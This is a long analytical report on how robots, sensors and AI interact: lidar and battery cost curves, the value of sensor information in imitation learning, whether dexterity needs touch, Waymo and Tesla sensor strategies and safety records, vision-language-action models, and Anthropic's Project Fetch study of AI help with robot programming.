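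The prospect of selling lidar to carmakers brought its price down. Velodyne introduced a 16-beam model for $7,999 in September 2014 (RoboticsTomorrow, *Breaking Through the Price Barrier for LiDAR Sensors*, 2014). At the start of 2018 it cut that model's price to about $4,000. The Drive expected the cut to help self-driving cars spread (*Velodyne Just Cut the Price of Its Most Popular Lidar Sensor*). Velodyne attributed the lower price to growing demand and automated production at a new factory (Vision Systems Design, *Velodyne drops LIDAR cost with eye toward autonomous vehicle deployment*, 2018).

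Chinese companies then cut the price much further. ThePrint reported in November 2024 that the next car lidar from Hesai, a Shanghai company, would cost under $200, half the price of its current one. The new lidar went into mass production in 2025. Nikkei Asia's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong* explains that Hesai had aimed for $500 in 2022 and went below that by making its own lasers, receivers and driver chips. These prices are only roughly comparable with Velodyne's, because a forward-facing car lidar covers a narrower angle than one that spins on the roof.

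Company accounts confirm that the $200 price was real and has lasted. RoboSense's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives product revenue of 958 million yuan from sales of 719,200 lidars, or about 1,330 yuan ($200) each, down from 2,700 yuan a year earlier. The company's cost of sales per lidar also halved, so a price war doesn't explain the whole fall, though a shift towards simpler models may explain part of it.

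Robot makers now buy lidar in large numbers. In 2025 RoboSense sold 303,000 lidars for robots and other uses outside cars, more than twelve times as many as the year before (Zheng, 2026, *China’s RoboSense, Hesai Ride Robot Boom as Lidar Sales Shift Beyond Cars*). Revenue from these sales rose much less, to 710 million yuan, which implies that the average price fell from roughly 8,000 yuan to 2,300 in a year. Most orders are for simple machines already in mass production. The home-appliance company Dreame, for example, ordered 10 million lidars from Hesai for robot lawn mowers.

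Lidar is the only part in this section with good evidence of a closed loop between robotics and sensors. Cheaper lidar lets companies sell more robots, and those companies' lidar orders help pay for the next, cheaper lidar. Robots accounted for about a third of the lidars that RoboSense sold in the first nine months of 2026, according to RoboSense (2026), and nearly all of the company's revenue growth in the first half of the year came from its robotics business. Some of that money also supports lidar for cars, since RoboSense developed two families of lidar chips on one shared design and uses one in a lidar for robots and the other in a lidar for cars.

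Robot makers also seem to pay more per lidar. Hesai shipped 638,100 lidars for cars and 91,600 for robots in its third quarter, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026). Yet Hesai's finance chief attributed more than half of the company's revenue to robotics. Even after subtracting all of Hesai's non-lidar revenue, that works out to at least 4,800 yuan per robot lidar, compared with about 800 per car lidar.

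The feedback loop is still new and uneven. Lidar for robots made up 56% of RoboSense's lidar sales in the first quarter of 2026, according to RoboSense (2026), but only about 25% in each of the next two quarters. So far, the loop has mostly put cheaper lidar on simple machines such as lawn mowers.

Automation and sensors might form a second feedback loop. In November 2026 RoboSense opened a production line that can make 500,000 lidars a year and needs only six operators at final assembly. The company puts its overall automation at 99%. Factory automation is clearly helping to make sensors, but nothing in the company's announcement suggests that the machines on the line use lidar or that progress in lidar made them better. Without evidence of that, this is a one-way spillover from automation to sensors.

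How much would robot makers have paid without the car industry? A rough answer comes from the experience curve, the regular fall in a product's unit cost with each doubling of the total ever produced. Suppose the cost falls by a fifth with each doubling. If robots account for a share s of all production, then without the other buyers the cost would be higher by a factor of

s^(log₂0.8) ≈ s^(−0.32).

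RoboSense and Hesai together sold about 2.5 million lidars in 2025, and 21% of them went into robots. With s = 0.21, lidar would have cost robot makers about 65% more if they had been the only buyers. This estimate is probably much too low, because the robot orders came only after carmakers had made lidar cheap. In 2024, RoboSense sold only about 25,000 lidars outside the car market. With s = 0.01, lidar would have cost robot makers more than four times as much.

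### Batteries and motors from electric cars

Lithium-ion batteries became cheap through demand first from makers of camcorders, laptops and phones, and then from makers of electric cars. Our World in Data puts the price of battery cells at $7,500 per kilowatt-hour in 1991 and $181 in 2018, adjusted for inflation. By 2010, just before electric cars began to sell in quantity, complete battery packs cost $1,474 per kilowatt-hour, according to McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*. A pack costs more than the cells inside it, so cell prices must already have fallen by at least 80% before electric cars had much influence. Pack prices then fell to $108 by 2025. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest part of that fall to excess factory capacity, fierce competition and a cheaper battery chemistry.

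In 2026 the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose 5% to $117 per kilowatt-hour, Kothari reported in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*. It was only the second rise since 2010. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) gives the 2025 price as $111 rather than $108, presumably after adjusting for inflation. Packs for electric cars cost $104 per kilowatt-hour. American tariffs, local production, and demand for batteries that store electricity for power grids and AI data centres all pushed the average up.

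AI can therefore improve robot parts but also raise their prices. RoboSense reports the same problem with lidar for cars, where demand from the AI industry made components scarcer and more expensive. Fields that share suppliers compete for the same parts, and models of shared knowledge leave out this competition.

Cheaper batteries have helped mobile robots less than the fall in prices suggests. VerWey estimates that a humanoid robot carries 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours. At average pack prices, 3 kilowatt-hours would have cost about $4,400 in 2010 and $350 in 2026, although robot makers pay more because they order small numbers of unusual packs. The saving is about $4,000 on a machine that costs at least $50,000. Batteries that hold more energy per kilogram probably matter more, because they let a robot work longer without getting heavier.

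Robots add almost nothing to demand for batteries. Amazon has about a million robots in its warehouses. If each carries a typical 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours, their batteries together hold as much energy as those of 13,000 to 40,000 electric cars with 75-kilowatt-hour batteries. Demand from robots alone would have taken a very long time to make batteries cheap. If robots accounted for a thousandth of all battery capacity bought, then by the experience-curve formula their batteries would cost about nine times as much without the other buyers.

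Robots help build the cars, and the car industry is one of their largest users. But the robots that weld and lift in car factories are mostly fixed arms that run on mains power and have few sensors for their surroundings. They help make electric cars cheaper without needing batteries or lidar themselves. This may create a feedback loop for robotics as a whole, but a weak one, because a different kind of robot benefits.

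Electric cars have done less for robot motors. A car needs one or two large motors that spin fast, while a robot's elbow needs a small one that turns slowly with great force. Robot makers gain more from the car industry's magnets, power electronics and suppliers than from its finished motors. Motors for drones and model aircraft have been more directly useful. MIT's Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot from 2019, uses motors of this kind.

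Most robot makers need joint modules, which combine a motor with gears, sensors and electronics. Hesai's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the company's third-quarter announcement, says that these modules usually account for more than half of a humanoid's material cost. So even if progress in phones and cars made every other part free, the materials would usually still cost more than half as much as they do now. Hesai shipped 23,405 modules in the quarter. Its revenue outside lidar, which also includes a 3D scanning product, was 90.5 million yuan, so the modules sold for an average of at most about 3,900 yuan ($580) each.

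### Parts that no other market made cheap

VerWey cites financial analysts who think industry can already mass-produce all but a few parts of a humanoid robot. The exceptions are touch sensors, sensors that measure force and twisting in every direction, and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line. Other researchers he cites are less optimistic, and find that skilled hand movements remain hard because of both hardware and software.

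Phones and cars contain parts that sound similar to robot parts but do a different job. A phone's touchscreen locates a finger by its effect on an electric field. It doesn't need to measure how hard the finger presses or whether it is slipping, as a robot must when holding a wet glass. A car's gearbox can have a little play between its teeth, but in a robot's shoulder, a tenth of a degree of play lets a hand one metre away move by almost two millimetres, enough to miss a screw hole.

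Too few robots are sold to create a mass market for such gears. China, by far the largest buyer, installs nearly 290,000 industrial robots a year. With six or seven motors each, those robots have about two million joints in total, while phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year. One Japanese company, Harmonic Drive Systems, controls 80% of the market for the type of precision gear it makes. VerWey says such established suppliers make excellent products but that their costs have stayed high.

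Small orders are an even bigger problem for robot hands, because companies disagree about how to build them. Each robot maker chooses its own combination of parts, so a supplier may have to make hundreds of different products in small batches. This keeps its margins thin and leaves it little money to develop better or cheaper versions. The high price then keeps orders small, and this feedback loop holds back progress.

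A large order from outside robotics could break it, as carmakers' orders did for lidar, but no other industry obviously needs millions of artificial fingertips. Other industries may help by supplying knowledge rather than finished parts. The lidar maker RoboSense used its experience with optics to design a touch sensor that fits in a fingertip, and its experience with the tiny motors inside lidars to design joint modules. It reported early demand for tens of thousands of these modules, with deliveries planned for the end of 2026. Hesai has also moved into joint modules, and its modules for robot hands went into mass production before those for the rest of the body.

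This kind of spillover has only just begun to reach the parts that phones and cars did not improve. 刘 names one robotics company, Sharpa, as the largest buyer of Hesai's modules. Hesai expects its yearly shipments to reach six figures in 2027. A humanoid has 20 to 30 or more joints, so 100,000 modules would supply at most 5,000 robots.

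## What do better sensors add to what a machine can do?

A better sensor makes a robot more capable only if its readings change what the robot does. Suppose a gripper picks up a small plug that fits its socket only one way up. The fingers hide the plug as they close, so the camera records the same picture whichever way up the plug is. A program that works from this picture alone can't tell which movement is right, so it fails half the time if both orientations are equally common. A larger neural network would do no better from the same picture.

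Information theorists call the general rule the data-processing inequality. If X is the state of the world, Y is the measurement and Z is anything that a computer calculates from Y alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. Which way up the plug is amounts to one bit. The picture contains none of that bit, so no calculation from the picture can contain any of it either.

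Under the rule, a program can still sometimes make up for a missing measurement. It can use a picture taken before the fingers closed, though this fails if the plug turns in the grip. It can have the arm turn the plug towards the camera, which takes time. It can also rely on experience, which can make a sensor unnecessary if there is enough of it. The table gives the best success rate that any program could reach with a fingertip sensor that reports which way up the plug is.

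| Plugs that arrive the right way up | No sensor | Sensor correct 80% of the time | Sensor correct 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

In the second row, the weaker sensor adds nothing. Out of 100 plugs, 90 are the right way up, and the sensor wrongly reports 18 of those as upside down. It correctly reports 8 of the 10 that are upside down. A reading of "upside down" is wrong more often than right, so the best program ignores it. The better sensor still halves the failures, from 10% to 5%.

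### Precision and the number of demonstrations

When real sensors fall short, they usually measure something too coarsely and seldom miss it altogether. More training can partly compensate for this, and *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) estimates how much it takes. The experiments, all in simulation, used imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations.

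The simulated robot arm had a two-fingered gripper. It pushed a square peg into a square hole with 4 to 10 mm of clearance in one task and stacked two slender blocks in another. For both tasks, the network received the arm's joint angles and 256-by-256-pixel images, with depth, from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. Scripts that had the exact position of every object produced the demonstrations. In a third task, where the arm rolled a ball to a target, the network received positions instead of images, and a program trained by trial and error produced the demonstrations.

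Xu and colleagues used the same learning method in more than 100 training runs, varying the tolerance and the number of demonstrations. They tested each network periodically, with 100 attempts per test, and averaged its three best results.

More demonstrations always reduced failures, but much less when the clearance was tight. With N demonstrations, the failure rate was proportional to N^−0.72 for a peg with 10 mm of clearance and to N^−0.19 for one with 4 mm. Halving the failures therefore took 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 mm and about 38 times as many at 4 mm. By the same fits, 50% success takes about 3,000 demonstrations at 10 mm and about 50,000 at 4 mm.

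From these results, Xu and colleagues worked out how many demonstrations each tolerance would need for a given success rate, and fitted the formula

log N = m/(P − c) + n.

Here P is the tolerance, and m and n are constants that depend on the task and the success rate. The constant c is the system's limit. As P gets close to c, the fraction and the number of demonstrations both grow without bound. For each task, a single value of c fitted all three success rates examined. The values were 2.35 mm for the peg, 2.75 mm for the blocks and 20.3 mm for the ball.

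An invented example, using base-10 logarithms with m = 2 and n = 1, shows how strongly the number of demonstrations needed depends on c, the system's limit. At a tolerance of 1.5 mm, a system with a limit of 1 mm needs 10^(2/0.5 + 1) = 100,000 demonstrations. If a better sensor lowers the limit to 0.5 mm, the system needs 10^(2/1 + 1) = 1,000.

| Tolerance | Demonstrations if c = 1 mm | Demonstrations if c = 0.5 mm |
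|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 100 | 63 |
| 1.5 mm | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 mm | 100 billion | 7,200 |
| 0.8 mm | Out of reach | 46 million |

At 3 mm, the better sensor saves only a few dozen demonstrations, so a company might reasonably record those instead of buying the sensor. At 1.2 mm, no company could record enough demonstrations to make up for not having it.

When Xu and colleagues removed the wrist camera in the peg task and trained again, the limit rose from 2.35 mm to 3.85 mm. For a peg with 4 mm of clearance, P − c shrank from 1.65 mm to 0.15 mm, so if m stayed the same, the fraction in the formula became eleven times as large. The limit probably rose because the wrist camera had given a close view of the hole. With 256 pixels across the image, a fixed camera covering a metre of the scene would have pixels about 4 mm wide, while a wrist camera covering 20 cm would have pixels about 0.8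 mm wide.

Better demonstrations also lowered the limit, without a change of sensor. The script in the main experiment was cautious and realigned the peg twice at the entrance to the hole, so very similar pictures came before different movements. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a script that pushed the peg straight in. The new script failed about half the time at 5 mm, compared with about 2% for the cautious one, but the researchers trained only on its successes. The limit fell to 1.27 mm. This improvement of about 1.1 mm isn't far short of the 1.5 mm gained from the wrist camera.

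The ball task shows the opposite dependence, since a network has to be large enough to use good measurements. A small network hardly improved with more demonstrations, even though it received the positions directly and didn't have to interpret images, while a larger network improved steadily.

The exact numbers are uncertain because each combination of tolerance and data size rests on a single training run, the curve's three constants are fitted to only five tolerances, and some of the values of N are extrapolations. For 90% success at 4 mm, the fit for that tolerance implies about 200 million demonstrations, while the general formula implies nearly 60 billion. The method is impractical at either figure, but the gap between them shows that the curve is unreliable close to the limit.

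Factory robots fit parts together far more tightly than 2.35 mm, using control rules that engineers derive from physics rather than from demonstrations. They can do this because the factory holds each part in a known position, which removes much of the need for sensing.

### Does dexterity need touch?

Xu and colleagues didn't give their robot a sense of touch, although inserting a peg involves contact. Cameras are poor at measuring contact because a hand hides what it holds, and a picture of a hand around an egg looks much the same over a wide range of grip forces. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second also leaves 33 milliseconds between them, and a cup that has slipped free falls about 5 mm in that time. A fingertip sensor that picks up vibration can detect the first small slip before the next picture.

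In 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the makers of humanoid robots were collecting the wrong data. Two of them, Figure and Tesla, chose methods that don't record force or touch. Figure planned to train its robots on first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. Tesla had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up.

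Brooks bases much of the argument on human hands. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a fallen match, and takes four times as long.

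Companies hope that a network trained on enough video will learn dexterity, as networks learned to transcribe speech, label photographs and write. The other part of Brooks's argument is that in all three cases engineers had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech software splits sound into frequency bands, using methods from the telephone industry. The networks that label photographs treat a cat in one corner the same way as a cat in the middle. Language models receive text already cut into words and parts of words. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

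The historical part of the argument is weaker. Newer image networks have far less built-in structure than those Brooks describes and do at least as well when they have enough training data. Early systems may have needed that structure because data and computing power were scarce. But touch data are still scarce, so the argument may hold for robots in the near term.

The match experiment is more persuasive, but it supports a narrower claim, that touch makes a delicate task much faster and more reliable for a person. The woman did light the match. She could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, but she had relied on her fingertips all her life and had no time to practise without them. The experiment doesn't show how well a robot could do without touch after long practice.

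OpenAI did something close to this in 2018 with a robot hand that learned to turn a block in its fingers until a requested side faced the right way. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but the researchers didn't use them and instead tracked the block and fingertips with external cameras. The control network had practised in simulation for the equivalent of about a hundred years. Touch was evidently unnecessary for this task, where a ring of cameras had a good view of the block. A kitchen robot has no such ring of cameras, and its hand often has to reach into a bag or behind a plate.

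Neither case isolates the effect of touch. Doing so would require training the same network on the same demonstrations with and without the touch readings and comparing the success rates, as Xu and colleagues did for the wrist camera. The plug example suggests that touch should add little when a camera can follow the result or when the same movement works whatever the hand feels. It should matter most when the object is hidden or the right movement depends on force or slip.

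Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, draws a similar distinction from videos of robots. Folding towels needs no finger sensing, because a pinch grip is enough and the robot's camera can check the grasp. Holson estimates the precision in these videos at 1 to 3 cm, which is enough for a towel but far too coarse for a peg with a few millimetres of clearance.

Missing touch data and missing touch sensors are also different problems. Video contains no forces, but a robot with touch sensors could learn the rough movements from video and the right forces from its own practice. Researchers are also working on recording touch directly. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what it touches,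 and the person feels some of the force at their joints.

Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but the companies he criticises have a much larger interest in it.

### Driving with and without lidar

Cars are the largest test of whether AI can replace sensors. Waymo's robotaxis use lidar and radar as well as cameras, so they can measure distances directly. Tesla relies on cameras, and its software has to work out distances from the images. The company announced in May 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from two of its models, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

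Suppose a camera records 50 pixels per degree, and software estimates a pedestrian's distance from their height in the image. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall covers about 49 pixels at 100 metres and 24 at 200 metres. An error of one pixel shifts the estimate by about 2 metres at the shorter distance and 8 metres at the longer one. The software also has to recognise whether the pedestrian is an adult or a child, because a child 1.2 metres tall covers as many pixels at 71 metres as the adult does at 100. Lidar measures distance by timing a pulse of light, so its error is usually a few centimetres regardless of the pedestrian's height.

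Better AI can close much of this gap. It can judge distance more accurately by telling a child from an adult, tracking how the picture changes as the car moves, and noting where a person's feet meet the road. An error of 2 metres at 100 metres rarely changes what a car should do on a city street. As with the weaker fingertip sensor, a more accurate reading doesn't help if the best action stays the same.

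A camera pointed at a low sun may record only white where a pedestrian is. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, that involved Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the company calls Full Self-Driving. 快科技, citing the news site Electrek, reported that sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras in each case. The regulator also demanded the background to an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "radar saves us".

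These crashes fit the information argument well, but we can't tell from them how much radar would have helped. About 3.2 million American Teslas have used the software, people also crash in fog and glare, and a human driver was supposed to be watching the road in each of these cars. According to the same report, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has privately conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would work better than cameras alone, but said at the time that no satisfactory radar was available.

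### What the safety records can and can't settle

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to the company. That is enough to measure their safety record. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, and crashes with serious injuries were 95% fewer. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires and that anyone can check. It also adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The figure for human drivers includes an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police.

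An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. Over roughly 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)).

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. In July 2026 the company's head of AI cited more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Waymo's comparison puts human drivers in Austin, where Tesla also runs robotaxis, at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, people driving 380,000 miles would have a 29% chance of being in no injury crashes, so Tesla's record was consistent with average human driving.

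Tesla's total had reached nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). Waymo had already driven more than 130 times as far by the end of June. Serious injuries are so rare that Tesla would need about 18 million driverless miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its injury rate is lower than that of Austin's human drivers.

Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September 2026 (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Cybercabs had eight crashes in the next two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened at no more than about 8 km/h while the cars were operating as driverless taxis. The two with reported injuries happened during high-speed trials with a test driver (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri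 İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*).

Even with equally long records, a difference in crashes between the two companies could have causes other than their sensors. Waymo's cars also use highly detailed maps, which they match with sensor readings to work out their exact position (Automotive Dive). They drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo has run a driverless service for years longer, and the two companies use different software and different rules for where and when a car may drive.

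A petition about Tesla's robotaxis shows how easily a software problem could be mistaken for a sensor problem. In October 2026 NHTSA began to assess the petition, which alleges that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). If the allegation is true, adding lidar probably wouldn't fix the problem, because lidar measures shapes and distances, while a car gets the speed limit from a map or a camera image of the sign.

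A change in where cars drive can also make a system look worse over time. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous Tesla critic Motorhead (2026) reports that crashes with the supervised version of FSD have grown faster than the miles driven. But the share of those miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, and city streets are harder. Some of the apparent decline in safety may therefore come from the roads rather than the cameras or software.

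A fair test would change only the sensors. Waymo could retrain its software on recorded drives with the lidar and radar data removed, and count how often it missed a pedestrian or misjudged a gap. Tesla could fit radar to some of its cars and drive them on the same routes as cars without it. Neither company has published such a test. The evidence so far suggests that a car with three kinds of sensor, detailed maps and long experience is safer than human drivers where it operates, but nobody has yet shown whether cameras alone can match it.

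### Why Waymo needs fewer sensors than before

Waymo's latest driving system, the sixth generation, has 42% fewer sensors than the previous one (Electrek), which may seem to show AI replacing sensors. It has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024), while the previous generation had 29 cameras and 5 lidars (Electrek).

Most of the reduction seems to come from better cameras. Waymo (2026) attributes the smaller number to a new 17-megapixel image sensor, which covers the surroundings with fewer cameras than 5- or 8-megapixel sensors would need. If all thirteen cameras have it, together they record 221 million pixels at a time, about as many as 28 cameras of 8 megapixels would. The car may therefore capture about as much visual detail as before with fewer than half the cameras.

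AI did contribute, since Waymo credits new algorithms for its radar's better performance in rain and snow and uses machine-learned models to get more out of each sensor. But Waymo kept the radars and nearly all the lidars. After years of improving its software, it still thinks each kind of sensor measures something the others can miss. It also had less reason to economise on lidar, which had become much cheaper.

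Waymo's safety record doesn't yet establish that the smaller set of sensors is safe. The company had driven nearly 200 million miles when it announced driverless operation with the new system in February 2026, so at least about 70% of the miles covered by its June figures came from cars with the older sensors. Waymo began public service with the new system later, in a vehicle called the Ojai (Waymo (2026)).

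### When better AI replaces a sensor

Software can replace a sensor when it can infer the missing fact from other measurements, past experience or a quick movement. For example, a network can learn to estimate distance in clear daylight by combining the many clues in a picture, and a robot can use a camera to check its grip on a towel. In such cases, each improvement in AI makes the extra sensor less valuable.

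Sensors and AI are complements when a sensor provides information that no other measurement contains. No network can reconstruct a pedestrian from a white patch of glare, or the force of a grip from a video that looks the same at any force. The robot needs both the measurement and software that can interpret it. As Xu and colleagues' ball task showed, a network that is too small gains little even from precise positions.

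A car's radar may be redundant for months and then decisive in a bank of fog. Average performance therefore understates a sensor's value to a machine that has to work without a human standing by. A camera may be enough for a demonstration in good conditions, but a service that runs all year also has to cope with the worst conditions in that year.

Whether AI and sensors are substitutes or complements also affects the feedback loop between robot makers and sensor makers. If better AI lets each machine carry fewer sensors, robot makers order fewer unless they build more machines. Waymo went from 40 cameras, lidars and radars per car to 23, so it has to build 74% more cars to buy as many sensors as before. The lower cost per car makes that more likely, and the company is expanding its Arizona factory towards tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Better AI should increase orders for touch sensors.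 Few robots can use detailed touch readings today, so software that could use them would give robot makers a reason to order the sensors in quantity.

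## What does progress in AI do for robots and sensors?

Robot makers benefit from AI research that wasn't about robots. A model trained on web pages already contains information about what a strawberry looks like, so a robot built on it doesn't have to learn that from its own experience. AI can take over part of an engineer's work, such as connecting a sensor or running an experiment. It can also improve sensors or extract more information from their readings.

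### From web pages to movements

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on pictures and text, mostly from the web, to answer questions about images. It writes its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) turned two of Google's vision-language models into robot controllers by writing movements as text. They divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave each step its own token. One action is a string of eight numbers: one to stop or continue, three to move the gripper, three to rotate it and one to open it. If the gripper can move 20 cm in one action, each step is about 0.8 mm.

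Each training example has the same format as any other question about a picture. The model receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do to pick up a can, and the correct answer is the string of numbers from a recorded demonstration. The recordings came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. Training turns the network into a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and puts out movements. Brohan and colleagues also kept some of the original web examples in the training data so that the model wouldn't lose what it had learned before. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) found that training directly on robot actions does degrade a model's visual representations.

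On familiar tasks, the new models did about as well as RT-1, an earlier controller trained on the same recordings without a vision-language model. All of them succeeded in 91–93% of trials. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-1's success rate was 32%, compared with 62% for both new models. Further tests varied the size of the network and how it was trained:

| Network | Training | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
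|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 35 million parameters | Robot data, no vision-language model | 32% |
| RT-2, 5 billion | Robot data only, from scratch | 9% |
| RT-2, 5 billion | Web data first, then robot data | 42% |
| RT-2, 5 billion | Web data first, then both together | 44% |
| RT-2, 55 billion | Web data first, then robot data | 52% |
| RT-2, 55 billion | Web data first, then both together | 62% |

In a network with 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), starting from web data raised the success rate from 9% to 42%. But 9% is too low a baseline, because nobody would choose a network that large for so few robot recordings. The much smaller RT-1 reached 32% with the same robot data. Compared with RT-1, web data added 12 percentage points at 5 billion parameters and 30 at 55 billion. Web data may help mainly by making very large networks usable when robot data are scarce.

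The models got better at identifying objects and interpreting instructions, but learned no new movements. In trials such as moving an apple to the cup of the same colour, or a can to a picture of a heart, the better of the two new models succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1. It did poorly at wiping with a towel or picking things up by the handle, because the kitchen recordings didn't teach these movements. It was also slow. The largest version ran on computers in a data centre and chose one to three actions a second, so even at its fastest, a slipped cup could fall half a metre between actions.

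Later models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence, also start from a vision-language model. The π models add a second network that produces smooth movements directly instead of strings of numbers. Models of this kind are still far from reliable on new tasks. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained several of them on 100 tabletop tasks, with 130 demonstrations of each task for each type of robot, then ran 22,500 trials on real machines. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 13% of its trials. The researchers' own model did best, completing 17%.

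A better vision-language model doesn't automatically make a better robot controller. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned a range of these models into controllers in the same way and tested them in three simulators. Starting from a vision-language model always beat training from scratch, but a model's scores on general tests poorly predicted how well it controlled a robot. Extra training on robot-related questions, such as judging depth or pointing to objects, didn't reliably help. The weak point was the image-processing part of the network rather than the language part.

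*StarVLA-α* (2026) reached a more favourable result, with stronger vision-language models generally producing better controllers. The difference may be because it trained one controller for all its benchmarks, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a separate one for each. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) gave a vision-language model further training suited to robots, kept everything else the same, and improved results by between 7.6 and 21.4 percentage points. According to *APT* (2026), however, a controller needs varied recordings of movement as well as web data to cope with unfamiliar kinds of objects and places.

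### General models at the controls

Some researchers control robots with general-purpose AI models, without training them further for robotics. In an early example, published in 2024, the language model GPT-4 planned a robot's movements in detail but relied on separate models to find the objects. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a simulated robot with two arms. At each turn, the model received three camera images and the position of the arms, and replied with where the grippers should go next. Ordinary software without any learned skills worked out the joint movements. They ran 50 trials of each of 42 tasks and compared the results with those of 40 models built for robots. The table gives success rates for Astra, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, π0.5 and the best of the 40 robot models.

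| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 (best robot model) | π0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied objects and scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% | 0.9% |

The rise from 0.9% to 22.5% between two general models is the clearest sign that progress in AI can carry over to robots, because the robot and its software stayed the same. The rise doesn't prove that the skill came from web data, since OpenAI may have included robot recordings in Astra's training. The comparison with the robot models also slightly favors Astra, because it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages and they did not.

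Astra's failures resemble RT-2's. It solved 40% of a set of arithmetic puzzles with physical pieces, while the robot models solved none. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which the best robot model did 59% of the time. In a tile game, it picked out the right tile in at least one trial but never completed the task, while one robot model succeeded in 90% of trials. Showing Astra an example of the task beforehand made its results worse on average.

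Tests on real robot arms support this. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), Astra first wrote its own program to control the robot, then planned one to three seconds of movement at a time. The researchers found it a capable planner, but judged that models trained for robots were still better at carrying out the movements. Some developers therefore use a general model to plan and a specialised one to move the robot, as *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes. *JustRUA* (2026) also cites a study in which the performance of Anthropic's Claude models depended strongly on how they were connected to the robot.

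### AI as a robotics engineer

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured how much an AI model helps people who are new to robots. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the four programming tasks that both completed, the Claude team took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. The Claude team gained most of its advantage when connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed wrong information online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and eventually got a hint from the organisers. The team without Claude was faster on other tasks, partly because the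 Claude team wrote nine times as much code and got distracted by side projects. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball on its own.

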